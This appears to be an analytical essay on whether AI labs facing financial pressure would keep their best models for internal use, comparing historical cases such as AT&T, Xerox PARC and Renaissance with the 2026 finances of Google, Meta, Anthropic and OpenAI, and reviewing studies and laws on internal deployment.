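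The decree did little to help AT&T's competitors in telephones. According to Watzinger and colleagues, AT&T's local phone companies kept buying equipment from AT&T's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. AT&T could therefore give away its knowledge and keep the income that paid for more research. That income became much less secure after the company's 1984 breakup, which also ended the fees the local companies paid towards research, according to the National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006).

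AT&T was slower to share inventions with its own customers than with other companies. Because it had no competitors, it could keep even a finished product from the public for decades. The historian Orville Butler wrote in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (2010) that AT&T often delayed new technology until it could earn an adequate return on it. A Bell Labs engineer built a telephone answering machine in 1934, but AT&T stopped the work and kept the invention secret, fearing that people would use the telephone less if someone could record them. According to Tim Wu's book *The Master Switch*, the story came out about 60 years later, when a historian found the engineer's notebook.

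### Xerox PARC

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center, PARC, in 1970, when it had almost no competition in modern office copiers. By 1973 its researchers had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could show windows. They also developed the laser printer and Ethernet, which offices still use to connect computers.

PARC kept few secrets. Its researchers published papers and showed the Alto to many visitors. In December 1979 they gave Steve Jobs and his engineers a demonstration, after Apple let Xerox buy $1 million of its shares. Xerox began selling the Star, its own commercial version of the Alto, in 1981 for more than $16,000. Apple's Macintosh, which used many of the same ideas, cost $2,495 in 1984.

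Xerox's copier income was also less secure than it looked. In 1975 the company settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its copier patents, and Japanese manufacturers then took much of the market. Xerox earned a great deal from the laser printer, probably more than PARC ever cost. But its sales staff, who knew how to sell copiers and printers, had little idea what to do with a personal computer, so Xerox gained little from PARC's work on them.

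### What made secrecy affordable

The firms that could delay releasing their research had a product that kept making money. Google has sold search advertising for more than 25 years, and Apple's iPod sales kept growing for seven years after launch. These firms also had no close rival, at least for a while. Google stopped holding back LaMDA within months of facing one.

Research cost these firms little compared with their profits. Apple's research budget in 2006 was about 13% of its gross profit, and the iPhone took only a small part of that budget.

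Money and a lead over competitors let these firms delay releasing their research, but waiting was more worthwhile when they could use the research themselves. Renaissance could trade on its secret, and Google could save electricity and buildings with its chip, the TPU, so each gained more the more it used its research internally. Google got no comparable benefit from LaMDA, and Xerox got very little from PARC's computer. Internal usefulness probably matters more than a company's wealth, since Google funded both the TPU and LaMDA from its advertising business.

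These cases may not be typical, because they are the ones people still write about. Many companies must have paid for secret research that came to nothing, and people seldom write about those.

### Do AI labs fit the pattern?

OpenAI and Anthropic are poor examples of firms that pay for secret research out of mature products. Based on figures in its share sale filing, Anthropic's research cost about 70% of its gross profit in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's research in 2025 cost about three and a half times its gross profit. Renaissance, by contrast, could have lost almost all of a year's profits from its Medallion fund and still paid its researchers.

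AI labs' products also become outdated in months rather than years. Renaissance's competitors could see only the prices at which it traded, mixed with everyone else's trades, whereas an AI lab's competitors can find the same improvements independently, even if the lab never sells the model.

Renaissance also had a reason to exclude clients that mostly doesn't apply to labs. Each extra dollar invested in Medallion lowered the return on the rest, whereas a model doesn't get worse at programming when more people use it. Distillation is a risk, but otherwise a lab with spare chips usually gives up money when it turns a customer away.

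A lab can still cut its costs with a model it keeps private, as Google did with its TPU chips. But Google was already very profitable when it built them, whereas OpenAI would first have to cover its losses.

### Google and Meta

Two companies with frontier models have a mature product that could pay for a model they keep private. Both earn most of their money from advertising, and both are spending more cash than they take in. The table below shows their free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure.

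| Third quarter of 2026 | Alphabet (Google's parent) | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Operating profit | $40.6 billion | $13.0 billion, or $22.9 billion without a legal settlement |
| Cash from operations | $42.3 billion | About $32.8 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | –$9.1 billion | –$2.1 billion |

The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and the Meta figures come from *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026).

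Alphabet could easily pay for a model it kept private. The division that includes Search and YouTube made $39.2 billion in operating profit in the quarter, a rate of about $157 billion a year. That is more than twice what Anthropic has committed to pay for computing over the coming year. Google's cloud business, which sells access to its AI models, earned another $11.1 billion. Even if keeping a model private eliminated all of the cloud profit, Alphabet as a whole would still have made $29.5 billion in three months. The actual loss would be far smaller, because cloud customers also rent computers and buy Google's chips, including for other companies' models.

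Alphabet has less cash to spare than its profits suggest. In the second quarter of 2026, it had its first negative free cash flow in at least a decade, according to The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026). Saran (2026) reported in *Alphabet borrows $100bn to pay for AI investments* that the company's debt had by then risen from $16 billion to $100 billion. In the third quarter, it sold $28.7 billion of new notes and $12.4 billion of new shares.

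The shortage comes from how fast both companies are building. If they had spent only as much on data centers and equipment as they did a year earlier, Alphabet would have had about $18 billion left over in the quarter and Meta about $13 billion. But they can't cut back to that level at once. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is more than Anthropic has promised to pay, but it equals only about two years of Alphabet's revenue, while Anthropic's commitments equal about eleven years of its revenue at October's rate.

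Meta has less money than Alphabet but would give up fewer sales by keeping its best models secret. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its revenue in the third quarter, and everything else it sold, including AI, brought in about $1.5 billion, or 2.4%. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recalled that the company was preparing to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before it had seen the models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms."

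Meta also faces large legal bills. A judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion in October over an old privacy scandal, which is more than its operating profit for the quarter, even excluding the settlement. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta plans to appeal.

Meta and Google could earn money from a model they kept private by using it to choose better ads or to train the smaller systems that choose them. A model that raised advertising revenue by 1% would bring Meta about $2.5 billion a year. Google would gain about $3.3 billion a year, based on the second-quarter advertising revenue of $81.6 billion reported in PPC Land's *Google search ads gain 17% to $63.3 billion while network drops 1%* (2026). These sums would help to justify a private model, but they are small compared with what either company spends on AI.

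Investors may still dislike the idea. Alphabet's shares fell in July when it raised its spending forecast, and Gerut quoted an analyst who found that Meta's investors still wanted to know how its spending would pay off. Zuckerberg can ignore investors more easily than most chief executives because he controls a majority of the votes. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027 so that it can issue more stock without weakening his control.

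Meta and Google have the money to wait before releasing their best models, but so far neither has done so. Meta released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called its first frontier model, on October 12, although it hardly depends on AI sales. It plans to sell the strongest version directly to businesses, according to 凤凰网's *Meta发布Muse Wonder模型 扎克伯格称已追上AI前沿竞争对手 OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026). Google released several frontier models that autumn.

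One reason may be that AI threatens the advertising that pays for it. Wallace (2026) pointed out in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms* that Meta wants its AI agents to shop for people, which could disrupt its advertising business. Jobs faced a similar choice when phones threatened the iPod, and decided to build one before someone else did. Google has even more to protect. Search brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, and if a tenth of that moved to a rival's better chatbot, Google would lose $6.3 billion a quarter, more than half of what its cloud business earns.

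## Could financial pressure make a lab keep its best model for itself?

A lab with large bills wants to use its best model wherever it earns the most, and selling access may not be the most profitable use. Financial pressure could therefore lead a lab to keep the model for itself. Google and Meta have released their best models even though they could afford to keep them private. OpenAI and Anthropic have less money to spare, but that doesn't necessarily make them more likely to release theirs.

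### Selling products instead of access

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, made this argument in July 2026. He thought the best way to profit from a frontier model depends on how far ahead it is:

- If one or two labs have a long lead, they should sell access at a high markup.
- If several labs are level, competition drives down the price of access, so they should sell the best products they can build on their models.
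- If a lab has a narrow lead, it may do best to keep its newest model and use it to build products that rivals can't build with older ones.

He thought OpenAI and Anthropic had narrow leads. He expected as many as five to seven labs at the frontier, because Chinese developers were releasing strong open-weight models, and Google, Meta and SpaceX cared less about profiting from AI. Most of the profit would then go to companies with the best products and enough computing power to run them. The labs were already selling products such as Claude Code and Codex, and a lab that competes with its own customers has less reason to supply them with its best model.

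A lab could follow this advice and still let the public use the model. If OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its best model, subscribers would benefit, and only developers who wanted to build their own products on the model would lack access. But if OpenAI used the model only to write ChatGPT's code, and ran the app on a weaker one, nobody outside the company would use the best model.

Selling access was not yet a poor business when Kantrowitz wrote. Anthropic's gross margin was about 85%, and Lorica (2026) found in *Anthropic's IPO* that its revenue per dollar of computing had risen from about 40 cents in early 2025 to about $2 by mid-2026. The ratio slipped in the third quarter, so Kantrowitz's claim may still prove right.

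A narrow lead may also not last long enough to exploit in this way. Labs replaced their flagship models every two or three months in 2026, and a company can easily take that long to review a new product's security and train its staff to use it. By then, rivals may have an equally good model.

Financial pressure can also stop a lab from restricting its competitors, as when OpenAI backed down over supplying Grok Build, which competes with its own Codex.

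### Using the model to make money directly

A lab could also use its model to trade on financial markets. Suppose a model predicts some price changes well enough to earn one trader $5 billion a year. If a second trader uses the same model, both buy the same shares, their orders push up the price, and together they earn less than $5 billion. If fifty firms have the model, so little profit may be left that none of them will pay much for it. The lab would earn more by keeping the model and trading with it than by selling access.

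A frontier lab would struggle to cover its costs through trading, though. Renaissance's Medallion fund averaged about $7 billion a year in trading profits between 2010 and 2018, according to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. Anthropic has to pay about ten times that for computing in the coming year.

Drug discovery could eventually bring in more. A patent would let the lab keep much of a new drug's value, but trials usually take years, and the lab has to pay for its chips in the meantime.

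A lab can earn money from software sooner, but it has to know what customers in each industry need. One frontier lab researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought labs had "vast incentives" to sell to the rest of the world, because labs know much less about every other field than about AI. On this view, a law firm or a drug company can often get more out of a model than the lab can, and will pay to use it.

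### Customers or research?

Labs know AI research better than any other field, so it is probably their most valuable use for a private model. But this research takes up chips that could be serving customers. For each hour of computing, the lab has to compare what customers would pay now with the value of getting its next model sooner.

Suppose a lab earns $6 billion a month from customers. For six months, it switches a tenth of the chips serving those customers to research and loses $3.6 billion in sales. The chips cost the same either way. The lab's next model will add $2 billion a month to its profit until a fixed date, when a rival overtakes it.

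| Effect of the extra research | Gain | Gain minus lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| The next model arrives one month sooner | $2 billion | –$1.6 billion |
| The next model arrives two months sooner | $4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| The next model arrives one month sooner and makes research 20% faster | $4 billion | $0.4 billion |

In the last row, the following model takes five months to develop instead of six. If that model also adds $2 billion a month, the lab gains another month of extra profit without moving any more chips. The gains keep growing if each new model speeds up research further, which is why people who expect AI to automate research also expect labs to favor research over customers.

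The revenue a lab would lose by moving chips from serving customers to research differs greatly between labs. In the first half of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7. While GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship, each dollar OpenAI spent on inference brought in about $1.50, partly because nearly half of that spending went to serving people who paid nothing. OpenAI would therefore have lost much less revenue than Anthropic for each chip it moved, although it was less able to afford any loss.

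Another researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. That is $10 of work per dollar of computing, more than either lab earned from customers. The figure is only an illustration, and it leaves out the chips that an AI doing research would need for its experiments. That extra demand means automating research could make the chip shortage worse.

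A lab can use its best model for research and sell it too, so it doesn't have to keep the model secret. If it is short of chips, it can raise the model's price to reduce demand, or stop serving an older model that earns less per chip.

The argument for secrecy also requires that selling the model helps rivals. If a lab sells a model that makes everyone's research 20% faster, it gets no further ahead. But a rival that is only a month or two behind probably has a model nearly as useful, so it would gain little from buying this one. Distillation is a more serious risk because it lets a rival improve its own model. A lab that is a year ahead could help its rivals a great deal by selling its best model, so it has the most to gain from secrecy.

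### Anthropic's plan to automate its research

In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the core of Anthropic's business is its plan to use AI to speed up AI development, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The aim is "closing the loop," or getting its models to build their own successors.

The phrase also appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how the company's work has changed since 2021. Engineers first wrote all the code themselves, then asked chatbots for short pieces of it, and then gave whole files to coding agents. Agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic has not reached and does not consider inevitable, agents would design and train new models on their own.

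Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Research has probably sped up by much less, since code is only one part of it and some of the extra code may be of little use. The share of the work that Claude directs is a better measure. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was leading a quarter of the work on its next models, according to CNA's *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

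The S-1 also gives an idea of how much computing this takes. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, cites a line saying that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September. In April, it exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock-based pay.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic's own use was worth about $5 billion in September, not far below the average of a little over $5.6 billion a month that customers paid in the third quarter. This assumes that the staff costs in Anthropic's accounts include stock-based pay, in which case the rest averaged about $160 million a month in the first half of the year. It also assumes that the 250-fold growth over eight months was steady, doubling about once a month. Growth was probably not that steady, so the true figure could be much lower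 or higher.

Neely stressed that this value is notional, because Anthropic doesn't pay itself the retail price. But if chips are so scarce that every token an employee uses is one Anthropic can't sell, the company gives up roughly what a customer would have paid for it. If some chips would otherwise sit idle, the cost is much lower.

Anthropic's plan doesn't require it to stop selling its best model. It seems to want sales to pay for automated research, and that research to produce better models to sell. Sales and research would conflict only if Anthropic came to see its chips as much more valuable for research than for serving customers, or decided that its rivals were learning too much from the models it sold.

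Some investors will pay for the research alone. The Information reported that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants to build a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs," had raised $650 million. Inherent, which is also trying to build self-improving AI, had raised $50 million, and Ricursive had raised $300 million for AI tools that design chips. The combined $1 billion would cover about five days of Anthropic's computing commitments for the coming year.

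### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues asked researchers whether labs would release models that could help with AI research. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier labs, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

Of the twenty who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Three of those six thought it would depend on the company. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for people who expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. That question is looser, so the 17 may include some of those who gave mixed answers.

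The table shows how many interviews included each reason.

| Reason to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and the risk of copying | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Customers can do things with it that the lab can't | 4 |
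| | | Secrets will spread anyway | 3 |

These researchers mentioned revenue and limited computing equally often, so they saw financial pressure both to release a model and to keep it in-house. A lab sells its model because it needs money, but it also can't afford enough chips to serve customers and do all the research it wants.

Some of them expected governments to set rules on transparency and testing. One frontier lab researcher thought that if a lab tried to keep such a model to itself, "the FBI would raid them." In 2026, the US government instead forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already on sale.

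The results are a useful guide to how people in the field reason, but a poor basis for a forecast. Half of the people who gave clear answers is only ten people. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. Claude sorted the answers into categories for the main results, and only one author identified the themes in the interviews, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed.

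So far, events have supported the minority who expected public release. The study defined the models broadly, as systems that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models." Claude was doing that in 2026, when Anthropic was selling versions of it to almost anyone. The majority could still be right about later models that replace researchers instead of helping them.

### What has happened since the early warnings

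Stix, Pistillo and colleagues predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that labs would use a growing number of their models only internally, possibly for as long as the models were in service. They gave two main reasons. AI could do the work of researchers, a lab's scarcest and most expensive employees, and give a lab with a few hundred of them the equivalent of tens of millions. Selling access to the models might then look unprofitable by comparison. They also thought the first lab to reach artificial general intelligence might gain an insurmountable lead, so a lab would want to keep its best models, and any information about them, from its rivals.

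Stix and colleagues had little evidence that this had begun. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, and held back Voice Engine, a model that imitates voices, for over a year. An Anthropic employee said that in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model that was just as good. None of these is a clear case of secrecy for profit. OpenAI spent the six months on safety work and improvements to GPT-4, and Stix and colleagues praised its caution with Voice Engine.

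Since then, labs have used their models much more internally but have also released them faster. By outside estimates, the wait between the end of training and release was about half as long for Fable 5 as for GPT-4. Anthropic restricted Mythos for only nine weeks after the announcement, and the reasons it gave were about misuse.

Release dates can't rule out secrecy, because they only cover models that a lab announces. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only internally leaves none of the traces, such as user reports and news coverage, that a model on sale does. A lab might also keep changing an internal model without ever finishing a version that it could date or name.

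Laws have begun to cover labs' internal use of their models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. But according to Kwon and Casper, regulators can't independently check what a lab tells them. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would punish violations only when a company releases a model to others.

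Rules that apply only to released models could make secrecy more attractive. A lab that sells its model may face a government review, a delay or an export ban, and it can avoid all of these by using the model only for its own research. This incentive is small when a review takes two weeks, but it would be much larger if the government could block a release for months, because the lab would lose the sales anyway and could use the chips for research.

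OpenAI is trying to build the kind of system that would test the prediction. Altman has set internal goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Kwon and Casper.

### When would a lab choose secrecy?

The simplest reply to all these arguments is that faster research doesn't pay this year's bills. Anthropic owes an average of $5.9 billion a month for computing, and a much better model in 2028 would bring in no revenue in 2027. If Anthropic stopped selling AI altogether and raised no more money, its cash would last about two years. OpenAI's would last about a year or less if it kept to its spending plans.

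A lab that kept its best model for itself could still sell weaker ones. It could also offer the best model only through its own apps, as Kantrowitz suggested, but it would then lose much of its revenue from developers. If Claude Code supplies 50% to 60% of Anthropic's revenue, as reports from the spring suggested, at least another 20% to 30% comes from businesses that use Claude in other ways, including in their own products, and pay by usage. Losing that much revenue would have left Anthropic with an operating loss in nearly every period of 2026 so far. Anthropic would lose less revenue if most of these customers settled for an older model.

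Kantrowitz thought this would be a particular problem for a lab about to go public. Anthropic has since gone public, but OpenAI has not. OpenAI is also already short of its sales targets, so it is in a worse position than Anthropic to turn developers away.

Altman rejected the idea in an interview the same week. He said of OpenAI's AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," and called the concentration of power "a terrifying thing." His words don't bind the company, and a chief executive who needs customers has a commercial reason to say them. Changing course openly would now be more embarrassing for OpenAI, but it could change gradually by releasing each model a little later than the last.

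In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly better off selling access to their best models. Their leads last weeks or months, their computing bills are growing, and customers pay several times what it costs Anthropic to serve them. Lower prices alone would probably not change this. A lab that earned less from each customer would lose less by turning customers away, but it would also have less money for the research that was supposed to make up for losing them.

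Keeping a model private would make more sense if it could do most of the lab's researchers' work and no rival was within about a year of matching it. The lab would also need enough cash, or income from other products, to wait for the results of that work. Google meets this financial condition most easily. Anthropic might meet it for a year or two, particularly if investors accepted research progress in place of sales.

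A lab that kept its best model for itself might not announce it, but a public company would find it hard to hide the decision completely. If Anthropic kept more of its chips for its own use, its computing costs would rise faster than its revenue for several quarters. Price cuts would have a similar effect on its accounts, so to tell the two apart, investors would also need to know how much computing went to research and how much to customers.
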